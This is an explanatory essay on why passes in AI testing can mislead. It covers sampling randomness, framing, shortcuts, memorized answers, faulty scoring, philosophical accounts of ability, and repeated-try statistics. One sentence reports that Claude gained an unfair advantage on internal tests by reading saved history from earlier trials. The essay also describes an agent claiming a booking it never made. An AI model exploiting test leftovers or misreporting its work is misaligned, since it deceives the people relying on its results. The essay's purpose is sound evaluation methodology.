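# False Success in AI Testing: Lucky Passes, Framing Effects and Surprising Failures

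## What a test of an AI system shows

People find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do by giving it a probe, which is any question or task, such as a programming job or a theorem to prove. When the system passes, people usually make a broader ability claim, such as "it can do algebra" or "it knows contract law". A false success is a pass that does not come from the ability people take the test to show. The answer is right, or was at least marked right, but it gives no good reason to believe the ability claim.

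In an invented case, an examiner tests an AI system's knowledge of pharmacology. She asks which of four drugs strengthens the effect of the blood thinner warfarin: fluconazole, rifampicin, carbamazepine or St John's wort. The system correctly picks fluconazole, and she concludes that it knows the subject. She then asks which drug weakens the effect of warfarin, and offers fluconazole, rifampicin, amiodarone and metronidazole. She is astonished when the system picks fluconazole again instead of the right answer, rifampicin.

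At least three explanations fit her two answers. The system may have guessed on the first question; with four options, a guess is right one time in four. It may have learned that medical texts often mention warfarin and fluconazole together without learning the direction of the effect. Or it may know a good deal of pharmacology and have made a mistake on the second question, as a competent student sometimes does.

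Her method is common. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes people who form an impression of a model's abilities by asking it a few science or mathematics questions, and calls this neither scalable nor scientific. Professionals use far more questions, but the paper finds that most of them report test scores as if they were the same thing as abilities.

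### Models, prompts and test setups

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build such models. They start with a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units, and feed it enormous amounts of data. Whenever the network makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. This stage is called pre-training. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can confirm as correct.

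No programmer enters a rule about warfarin, so nobody can check the code to see whether the rule is there. Most of what people believe about a model's abilities therefore comes from testing it.

A prompt is the text that a user or tester gives the model. It may be just a question, or it may also include instructions, worked examples and whole documents. Few people use a model on its own. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from the system around it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. An agent is a system that acts over many steps, for instance by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to try next. A scaffold is the software that lets a model work this way.

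For an agent, the test setup includes the question, the scaffold, the tools, the files on the test computer, any limit on time or length, and the scorer. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its scaffold together. It also distinguishes the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome. An agent may end its transcript by announcing that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A scorer that reads only the announcement would pass that agent.

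### Why the same prompt can give different answers

At each step a language model computes a raw value for every token it could produce next. A function called softmax turns these values into probabilities, and the software then draws one token at random, so that likelier tokens come up more often. This weighted draw is called sampling. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, a setting named temperature controls it. If token *i* has the raw value *z_i*, its probability at temperature *T* is

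p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with raw values of 2 and 1. The first has a probability of 73% at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, its probability approaches 100%.

Suppose the examiner's system gave fluconazole a probability of 40% and each of the other three drugs 20%. In a hundred runs of her first question, it would answer correctly about forty times. She ran the question once and saw "fluconazole", and her screen would have looked the same if the probability had been 99%.

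The same prompt can produce different outputs even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. Providers process many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order gives slightly different totals. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one is chosen, and everything after it may differ too. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab identified batching as a primary reason for the variation users see. The paper also cites experiments by Atil and colleagues, in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages when the same tests were repeated at temperature zero.

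Measurements on several kinds of chip in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) indicate that small disturbances matter less when a model's probabilities lie close to 0 or 1, and when answers are short, because fewer tokens can change. An overall score can also stay steady while results change on individual items, such as the one the examiner looked at. For *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 write test cases for the same 43 software requirements three times. The success rate stayed close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the requirements.

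### Three claims that a pass may support

Researchers usually test a system with benchmarks rather than single items. A benchmark is a fixed collection of probes with a rule for scoring the answers, and the score is usually the percentage of right answers. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes one well-known benchmark, MMLU, as some 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, from anatomy to world history.

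In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and identified the phenomenon, task and metric in each. The task and metric stand in for the phenomenon, which nobody can measure directly. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. The test records only these matches, and people infer mathematical reasoning from them.

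The examiner's first question could likewise support any of three claims, and she went straight to the widest.

The narrowest claim is that the system solved the item once, which a single correctly scored run can establish. To show that the system solves the item dependably, a tester has to repeat the run, because a system may succeed nine times in ten on one task and only half the time on another. Anthropic's engineers run several trials of each task for this reason. Sometimes the narrow claim is enough, as when a person needed one working program and now has it.

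A wider claim is that the system correctly answers questions like this one, in this case questions about how drugs interact. To test that claim, the examiner needs to decide which questions count as "like this one" and pick many different ones fairly from that range. Repeating the same question a thousand times would not help. Bean and colleagues give an example of poor selection. Problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators, contain numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score on them would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

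The February 2026 *New Report* from NIST, the US government's standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is always harder to estimate, because the benchmark's questions are only a sample and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. NIST's statisticians found pairs of models that differed significantly on the fixed set of questions but not in generalized accuracy. Such a result shows that one model did better on the test, but not yet that it is better at that kind of question. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

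NIST's analysis also shows that different patterns of failure can produce the same average score. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of problems, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, failures were concentrated on particular questions, and repeated attempts at the same question gave more consistent results than on the logic problems. The average alone doesn't reveal this difference, which affects what precautions are useful. For the table problems, it helps to find out which questions the models fail, while for the logic problems it helps to ask each question more than once.

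The broadest claim is that the system has a general ability, such as knowing pharmacology or being able to reason. No number of questions of the same kind can establish this alone. The examiner also needs reason to think that her questions cover the main parts of pharmacology and that a system could not answer them without that knowledge. Researchers call the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures its construct validity, a term borrowed from psychology, where testers faced the same problem with traits such as personality. Of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity.

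A benchmark's name can make a result seem to show more than it does. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ananya quotes, pointed out that a system can beat people on a benchmark named after an ability without beating them at the ability itself. Ananya's article concerns models from 2024 and before, but the point does not depend on the model. The Winograd Schema Challenge, for instance, was known as a test of common sense. It requires a system to identify which of two things a pronoun refers to. That may take common sense if the sentences are well made, but it is only a small part of what people mean by the term.

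### False success and false failure

False success has six main causes, and more than one can be at work in the same pass.

- By chance, the system guesses right or sampling happens to land on the right answer, and the same probe would often fail on another run.
- Through selective reporting, someone makes many attempts and shows the world the ones that passed.
- Framing produces a pass when the result hangs on wording, format or setup that should make no difference.
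- A shortcut is a cue or rule, such as "where warfarin appears, choose fluconazole", that gives right answers without the ability.
- Memorized answers come from training data that already contained the test.
- With faulty scoring, the scorer accepts an answer that is wrong or a job that the system never did.

Some false successes are easy to miss, even for people who build the systems. Anthropic's engineers found that their model Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by examining the saved history of earlier trials, which nobody had cleared. Concern about memorized answers is widespread enough that in July 2026 NIST announced a programme to test models on data it keeps from their developers, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported.

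A false success is no evidence that the system has the ability being tested. The system may still have it, because even a capable system can pass a test by guessing.

A test can also produce a false failure, in which a system has the ability being tested but fails because of how it was tested. Anthropic's guide gives an example from CORE-Bench, a benchmark on which agents reproduce the results of published research. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher then found that the scorer marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness, so their answers could not be reproduced exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. When a leading model scores zero over many trials, Anthropic's engineers now consider a broken task a more likely cause than an incapable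 agent.

The examiner should also not be too quick to conclude that the system knows no pharmacology, because she would again be basing a general claim on a single item.

### What AI systems can do in December 2026

Whether AI systems have real abilities is no longer much of a question. What needs care is which ability claim a given result supports.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. The causes of false success can hardly explain this result, because nobody could guess 17 million valid lines and there was no earlier proof to memorize.

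Progress in software work has been fast too. The evaluation group METR measures it with a time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR researchers, defines this as how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes with 50% success, so a model still fails about half the tasks of that length. METR's original measurements showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were still rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

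The same systems do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America also reported. Researchers call it jaggedness when a system does well on some tasks and fails at others that look similar or easier to people.

An overall score hides such differences. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Epoch's staff also gave both models tasks from their own working week, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026)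 reports an average score of 65% for each model. It suggests that benchmark scores run ahead of practical use because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that by then topped the index. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

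## The difference between an ability and a lucky success

Saying that a pass does not come from an ability requires some account of what an ability is. Philosophers were debating this long before there were AI systems to test, and one of their stock examples is a lucky dart throw. *Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern, 2024) describes Susie, an uncoordinated five-year-old who can barely hit the board and hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. If she aims at the bullseye and hits it, that one success does not show that she is skilled at darts.

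In 1976, the philosopher Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime and cannot do it again. Kenny added that he himself never knew whether "seize" was an exception to the "i before e" rule, so he guessed, and got it right about half the time. He denied that he could spell the word, even when he spelled it correctly.

Philosophers distinguish a general ability to do a certain kind of thing from a specific ability to do it at a particular time and place. Nobody disputes that, as Mandelkern notes, doing something once doesn't show that a person can do it in general. They disagree about whether Susie was able to hit the bullseye on the one throw when she did. Kenny and many later philosophers say she wasn't, because ability requires control and she had none. Mandelkern says she was, because anyone who tries to do something and does it was able to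 do it on that occasion.

His evidence is how people judge chances. If asked how likely it is that Susie will be able to hit a bullseye at three o'clock, most people would answer 0.1%. If ability required control, they should answer zero, because they already know she has no control. Their answer also differs from the chance that she will hit a bullseye. If it is a toss-up whether she will throw at all, that chance falls to 0.05%, but the chance that she *can* hit one stays at 0.1%.

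"It can do algebra" and "it knows pharmacology" are claims about general abilities, so one right answer doesn't establish them on either view. The examiner who saw one right answer about warfarin may conclude, on Mandelkern's view but not on Kenny's, that the system was able to answer that question on that run.

### Would she succeed if she tried?

The best-known theory of ability, called the conditional analysis, goes back to David Hume in 1748. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. This explains the doubt about Susie, who will almost certainly miss if she tries again, and it allows that people have abilities they are not using.

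The conditional analysis also has well-known counterexamples. Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological horror of small red sweets. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, since nothing is wrong with his hand, but he cannot bring himself to choose it. The conditional is therefore true of him even though he lacks the ability. A good golfer who tries to sink an easy putt and misses has the ability, but the conditional is false of her. Defenders of the analysis can reply that she kept the general ability to sink such putts and lacked only the specific ability to sink that one.

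In a third case, a lift has crossed wires, so the button for the second floor leads to the third and vice versa. A visitor who tries to reach the second floor will fail, but she can get there by trying for the third. Mandelkern and colleagues revised the analysis to allow for this. On their version, a person is able to do something if there is some action open to her such that, if she tried that action, she would do the thing.

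A crystal glass packed in styrofoam won't break when someone strikes it, but it is still fragile. Philosophers call the packing a mask, an obstacle that stops a power from showing without removing it. Because fragility survives a mask, some philosophers prefer to treat abilities as dispositions like fragility. Michael Fara, for example, holds that a person has an ability if she is disposed to do the thing when she tries. Randolph Clarke objects that if something would stop her, and it is not up to her whether it does, then in an ordinary sense she can't do it. Much of this disagreement goes away once both sides say whether they mean the general or the specific ability. A tester who sees a failure likewise has to decide whether the system lacks the ability or something in the test is masking it.

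Romy Jaster drops the conditional and argues that a person has an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to succeed. This correctly counts the golfer as able and Susie as not. Testers do something similar when they report a percentage. But somebody still has to decide which situations are relevant, and a single percentage doesn't distinguish between two quite different ways of being unreliable.

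### Control, and success across circumstances

A novice might happen to solve a Rubik's cube while blindfolded and balancing on one leg. Kikkert (2022), in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, grants that in a thin sense the novice was able to do it, since it happened. But when people say that someone can read Urdu or play the saxophone, they also mean that her success is robust. Kikkert argues that success can be robust in two ways.

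One is local control, which a person has over what she does if she would also have succeeded in all the nearest alternatives, where things go slightly differently. The further away the nearest failure is, the more control she has. The novice has none, because turning the cube the other way just once would have left it scrambled.

The other is availability across circumstances, which Kikkert calls global availability. A learner driver may park with real control on a quiet street, so that she would still have succeeded from a slightly different angle, yet be unable to park in most of the places where drivers have to. Availability without control is also possible. Anyone can roll a number lower than six with a fair die almost anywhere, and will succeed five times in six, but by chance rather than skill.

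A chance pass lacks local control. Rerunning the identical probe changes only the random draws, so a rerun is about as near an alternative as a tester could find. If the system often fails on reruns, its pass was like the novice's cube. A framing-dependent pass may have plenty of local control, because the system may answer correctly every time it sees that exact wording. It lacks availability, like the learner's parking, because the success disappears under a wording or format that should make no difference. The boundary between the two kinds of pass is not sharp. If a system passes with a question mark at the end of the prompt and fails without one, the two prompts are so similar that the pass could also be said to lack local control.

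Kikkert requires success in *all* the nearest alternatives, not just most of them, because small chances of failure add up over a long task. If a translator has a 99% chance of getting each sentence right, each correct sentence looks like skill, but the chance of getting a hundred independent sentences all right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A flawless translation would then depend heavily on luck. The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent whose task takes a hundred steps.

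Taken literally, the demand that a model never fail in similar cases is too strict for a language model. Sampling leaves some probability on a wrong token in almost any answer, so there is nearly always a similar case in which the model fails. By this standard, a model that is right 999 times in 1,000 would have no more control than someone rolling a die. It makes more sense for the required reliability to depend on the task. To translate a hundred sentences without a mistake nine times in ten, a translator needs to get each sentence right about 99.9% of the time. For a single question whose answer someone will check, 95% may be enough.

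### What it means for a model to "try"

Theories of human ability rely on trying, choosing or intending, and it is unclear whether a language model does any of these. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, keep the conditional analysis but define "trying" in a way that doesn't require a will. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task when it "tried", and it counts as trying when its output is best explained as directed at the task.

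To find out whether ability is the best explanation for a correct answer, a tester can change the input. The answer should change if the new input calls for a different one, and otherwise stay the same. Suppose a model answers "57" when someone asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, then replacing 23 with 24 should produce 58, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should still produce 57. If the prompt had first told the model to output 57 whatever the question, the original answer would still be correct, but it would stay at 57 when the numbers changed, showing that the model was following the instruction rather than adding.

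The warfarin examiner made a change of the first kind without planning to when she replaced "strengthens" with "weakens". The answer should have changed but did not, which is weak evidence that the system was not working out the direction of the effect.

Harding and Sharadin add the condition about trying because reliable success alone is not enough. They imagine Kevin, who separates Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have seen all of these vases with their labels before and memorized which were forgeries. Or he may be sorting the battered vases from the well-kept ones, in a collection where the battered ones happen to be the forgeries. Either way, his perfect score doesn't show that he can detect a forgery.

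Their procedure for testing a model follows from this. The tester writes many queries and runs them under several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts and sampling settings. She throws out every output that does not count as an attempt, then checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the remaining attempts under at least one set of conditions.

Suppose a model adds correctly when the prompt reads "What is 23 + 34?" but gives wrong totals when it reads "What is the sum of 23 and 34?". The sum is the same in both prompts, so the answer should be the same too. Although one favourable set of conditions is enough to show an ability, the test for trying, strictly applied, disqualifies the correct answers as well as the wrong ones, which leaves no support for the claim that the model can add.

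In some cases this is too harsh. The model might respond to the second wording by briefly explaining what a sum is, without giving a total. Harding and Sharadin themselves think that a good prompt, such as one with worked examples, can get a model to attempt a task it otherwise wouldn't. The poor wording would then be masking the model's ability to add.

Testers can learn more by looking at what the model does when it fails and by trying new numbers in the wording that works. If the model correctly adds hundreds of unfamiliar pairs in that one format, it is fair to conclude that it can add when asked in that way. If it gets only familiar pairs right, it probably memorized the answers.

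How much the limitation matters depends on how the model is used. Harding and Sharadin allow that a model may have some abilities only in a particular deployment. On some customer-service sites, people choose from a fixed menu and software writes the prompt, so the awkward wording never reaches the model. Similarly, Kevin could earn his living at an auction house that handles only vases he has already seen.

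The test works less well for some tasks, such as translation, where nearly any change to the input should change the output, leaving few harmless changes to try. Two explanations may also predict the same behaviour in every case a tester can set up. Harding and Sharadin accept that choosing between them may require looking inside the model, at how it represents the input and what it computes from it.

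### Competence, performance and luck

Linguists and psychologists use a related distinction, drawn by Noam Chomsky in 1965, between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, what a person does with that capacity on a particular occasion. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question. Similarly, a model not trained to answer questions may be unable to reply in the required format but still give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one.

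Both examples are false failures. In a false success, a model performs well without having the competence. Van Duijn and colleagues warn against the matching mistakes of seeing human traits too quickly in a model's output and dismissing a capacity because the model doesn't exercise it in a human way.

Ernest Sosa asks what produced a success. A performance is accurate if it succeeds, and apt if it succeeds *through* the performer's competence. Susie's throw was accurate but not apt. Whether a success is apt is a different question from whether the performer would have succeeded again, as an example that Kikkert discusses shows. The archer Artemis hits a target, not knowing that the god Apollo has bewitched every other target on the range so that no arrow can reach them. She would have missed any other target, so by one way of counting her success was fragile, but she hit this one by skill.

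Kikkert replies that only alternatives at least as normal for the task as the actual situation should count, and a bewitched target is not normal. That seems right, and it applies to AI testing too. When all but one of the tasks in a set are broken, an agent that solves the working task may have done so entirely by skill, even though it would have failed the others.

Philosophers of knowledge call this kind of luck "epistemic luck". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* uses the term for the various ways someone's belief can be true by accident, as when a student guesses "C" on a multiple-choice question and is right. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) applies the idea to AI, using experiments in which a language model had to act and explain why its action should work.

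In one experiment, the model tried to make code faster by choosing among twelve instructions to a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a chip can run. It could see only indirect readings from the chip. Its actions helped 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements only 41% of the time. For one program, it proposed handling several numbers at once to reduce cache misses, which make the processor wait for slower memory. The program ran slightly faster, by at most 1.3%, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2%, so the gain must have come from something else.

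A second experiment, on choosing settings for training a neural network, gave the opposite result. The model could watch the training error directly, and its explanations held up 90% of the time while its actions helped 60% of the time. In one round it correctly identified why training had become unstable, but the error still rose from 0.77 to 1.17 after its fix.

Chacón Sartori classes the compiler results as epistemic luck, which in Sosa's terms makes them accurate but not apt. That label fits the model's explanations better than its actions. An action that helps 72% of the time is not a fluke like Susie's, and Chacón Sartori traces these successes to sound rules of thumb that the model absorbed in training. A mechanic with wrong ideas about why a repair works may still be good at repairs. These passes are therefore false successes if they are taken to show that the model understands why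 the code got faster. They may be genuine evidence that it can speed up code, depending on how often a random pick from the twelve instructions would also have helped. The experiments covered two domains and one model architecture, and Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty in the explanation scores at 10 to 15 percentage points.

### An exact definition, and two objections

A pass is a false success, relative to an ability claim, when the ability named in the claim does not explain the pass.

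The definition is relative to a claim because one pass can be genuine for a narrow claim and false for a wide one, as with the model that adds in only one format. It applies to individual passes rather than whole systems because even a capable system can guess. If a scorer accepts a wrong answer, the ability to answer correctly cannot explain the pass. The definition depends on what explains the pass rather than on the success rate, because someone like Artemis can succeed by skill in a place where almost every other attempt would fail. Reruns and variants are usually the best evidence about the explanation, but failures around a pass do not by themselves make it false.

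One can rightly object that no ability works everywhere, so some dependence on circumstances is harmless. In John Greco's example, which Kikkert takes up, a baseball player has the ability to hit fastballs even though he can't hit them in the dark or with sand in his eyes. Which circumstances matter also depends on the ability being claimed. If the claim is that Jane can swim a mile in very cold water, it doesn't matter whether she could do it if there were also enormous waves.

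An AI system can have an ability and still fail in abnormal circumstances, such as when half the question is missing from the prompt. Putting the same four answer options in a different order is a normal variation, and a system that fails because of the order does not have the ability that people thought it had. Many cases fall in between, such as a very long document or an unusual file format, so the tester has to say in advance which circumstances the claim covers. Otherwise, the claim's defenders can call the circumstances abnormal after every failure, and its critics can always find some setting in which the system fails.

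Another objection is that "luck" is the wrong word. A system that relies on a shortcut may pass the same test every day for a year, and nobody would ordinarily call that lucky. Duncan Pritchard's definition of the luck that rules out knowledge, as given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports this objection. He counts a belief as true by luck if it is actually true but would be false in nearly all nearby situations in which the person formed it in the same way. An example is a card player's correct guess that the top card of a shuffled 32-card pack is the jack of hearts. A shortcut's success doesn't meet this definition, because the shortcut will probably give the right answer on the next item of the same test too.

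The objection is right about the word, but the definition still stands because it does not mention luck. Kevin sorts vases by their condition, so he is not lucky with any particular vase. His method works because the battered vases in this collection happen to be the forgeries. It would fail on a forgery in perfect condition, which the claim that he can detect forgeries plainly covers. Harding and Sharadin add that if a simple rule gave the right answer for every vase, it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries by using it. So a simple method is a shortcut only if it fails in some case that the claim covers.

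Some kinds of luck don't undermine knowledge or ability. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a bank robber's mask slips for a moment and the teller sees that he is the president of the bank. She was lucky to be looking up, but she knows who robbed her. Likewise, a model may understand drug interactions because a textbook got into its training data by accident, but its right answers are still genuine successes.

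## Passes that come from chance and selective reporting

The examiner who saw one right answer about warfarin can calculate how far it should change her mind. Suppose she starts out undecided, with a 50% chance that the system has the ability and a 50% chance that it only guesses. She assumes that an able system passes 90% of questions of this kind and that a guesser facing four options passes 25%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives

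P(able | pass) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 0.78

Her belief should rise from 50% to 78%. If 100 able systems and 100 guessers took the test, 90 of the able systems and 25 of the guessers would pass, so 90 of the 115 systems that passed would be able.

Now suppose that a colleague put the question to the system five times and showed her only the best result. Nearly all the able systems would pass at least once in five tries, but so would 76 of the 100 guessers (1 − 0.75^5 ≈ 76%), so her belief should rise only to 57%. If the colleague had picked the best of twenty tries, it should barely move from 50%. But if the system passed all five tries, her belief should rise to 99.8%, because a guesser does that only about once in a thousand times.

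The colleague could fix this by reporting how many tries passed. If only one of the five passed, her belief that the system is able should fall to about 0.1%, since an able system would hardly ever fail four times out of five. Even three passes should leave her at 45%, slightly below where she began.

These figures depend on the starting belief. If she had given the system only a 10% chance of being able, one pass would have raised that to 29%, and five out of five would still have raised it to 98.5%. The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent and that the system is either able or guessing. A system that always chose fluconazole when it saw warfarin would also pass all five runs. Repeating one question can therefore make a lucky guess very unlikely, but it cannot rule out a shortcut or a memorized answer.

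### Two ways to count repeated tries

Researchers use two measures for repeated tries, and their names are confusingly similar. If a system passes a task with probability *p* on each independent try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and

pass^k = p^k

is the chance that all of them do. For a system that passes one time in five, ten tries give a pass@k of 89% and a pass^k of about one in ten million. Both numbers describe the same system on the same task.

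Pass@k measures whether a system solves a task in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k measures whether it solves the task in all of them. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents serve the customers of a shop and an airline, introduced pass^k because an airline has to get every customer's booking right. Pass@k suits work such as programming, where a programmer can run ten candidate programs through automatic tests and keep one that works.

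In practice nobody knows *p*, so testers estimate both measures from *n* runs, of which *c* succeeded. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*. The first formula gives the share of those picks that contain at least one success, and the second gives the share that contain only successes. Both assume the runs are interchangeable, which is wrong if an earlier run affects a later one, as happened in Anthropic's tests through uncleared trial history.

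The two measures can differ greatly on real work. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave the instructions from a 2016 statistics competition 20 times to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. Each time, the model had to write a script to estimate a treatment's effect in 7,700 datasets. Three of the scripts did not run. Eight were about as accurate as the middle-ranking human experts in the competition. Two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations, on a scale where 0.8 counts as a large effect.

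If matching the middle-ranking experts counts as a pass, the formulas give a pass@5 of 95% and a pass^5 of 0.4%. Someone who ran the prompt five times and published only the best script would nearly always publish one that passed. The first two scripts happened to be the two worst, so a tester who stopped there would have concluded that the model could not do the job.

Repeated tries also reveal patterns of failure that an average score hides, as in NIST's analysis. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Each model tried each task 20 times, and the software reset the company's records before every try. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of all tries, and it passed all 20 tries on 47.5% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been only about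 0.03%. Its failures were therefore concentrated in roughly half the tasks.

The smaller model Qwen3.8-27B passed 51.7% of all tries. It passed 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% of them every time. About 21% of Qwen's passes therefore came from tasks it never failed, compared with about 71% of Claude's. A single pass by Qwen was much more likely to be due to chance than one by Claude, and a person who saw only that pass could not have told whether it was.

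### When one success in many is enough

One success in several attempts is enough if someone can recognize it. A mathematician who gets ten attempted proofs can check them, or have a computer do it, and discard the nine that fail. But a doctor who gets ten conflicting answers about a drug gains little from knowing that the right one is probably among them if he can't tell which it is.

In September 2026 OpenAI used this approach on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settled a question that had been open for about 90 years. A passage quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the company had set its agents to work on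 all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents reached this proof after 88 hours, and translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reported that there were 10,000 agents.

Failed attempts by those agents don't weaken the proof, however many there were. They do matter for a broader claim, such as that the system can solve a Millennium problem on request. Evaluating that claim requires counting the problems the system tried and failed to solve.

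OpenAI announced in a post of 21 September 2026, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that the same model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. Eight days later, the advisory group (AGMAI) recommended in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) that a laboratory releasing many results at once should also explain how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve.

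OpenAI released the results on 6 October, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised statistics on the number of problems attempted. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the release contained 722 papers in 372 groups and that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. That is a success rate of about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) adds that OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Full solutions therefore came to about 6% of the problems attempted.

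Solving even 6% of 4,000 open mathematics problems is a major achievement, and Leech and colleagues call the rate "insanely impressive". But "more than 100 problems solved" and "9% of problems solved" create different expectations about the next open problem someone gives the model, which it will probably fail to solve if its success rate is 9%.

Leech and colleagues also point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. An easier list of problems would be enough to explain the difference, even if the model had not become worse, because the rate depends heavily on which problems are included. AGMAI was therefore right to ask how laboratories choose their problems as well as how many they try.

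This selection was also milder than the one in the examiner's case. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI was mostly not picking the best of many tries at each problem, so the 9% is closer to a pass@1 than to a pass@k with a large *k*.

### A threshold between ability and lucky guesses

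Susie's one bullseye in a thousand throws is clearly too few to show a general ability, but it is less obvious how many would be enough. To separate stable capability from "lucky guesses", Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, count a model as capable of a task if it succeeds on at least one try in eight, or 12.5%. They chose eight because it is a common number of tries to run in parallel, and a model at the threshold will on average get one of the eight right. It will still get none right about a third of the time.

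They count a model as incapable of a task if its success rate is below about 2.3%. This limit comes from a statistical rule of thumb that if *n* tries all fail, the true success rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. They used 128 tries, and 3/128 is about 2.3%. They call tasks between the two limits "transitional".

The proposal was part of an argument about whether training can give a model new abilities or only bring out those it already has. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each step right 30% of the time. It will solve the whole problem 0.24% of the time (0.3^5), so 128 tries will usually produce no success. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the rate for the whole problem rises to 17%, which is past the threshold. Wang and colleagues tested this by training models on single operations in made-up systems of algebra and then giving them problems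 with two to five operations. The models' success rates on whole problems correlated with the product of their success rates on the steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

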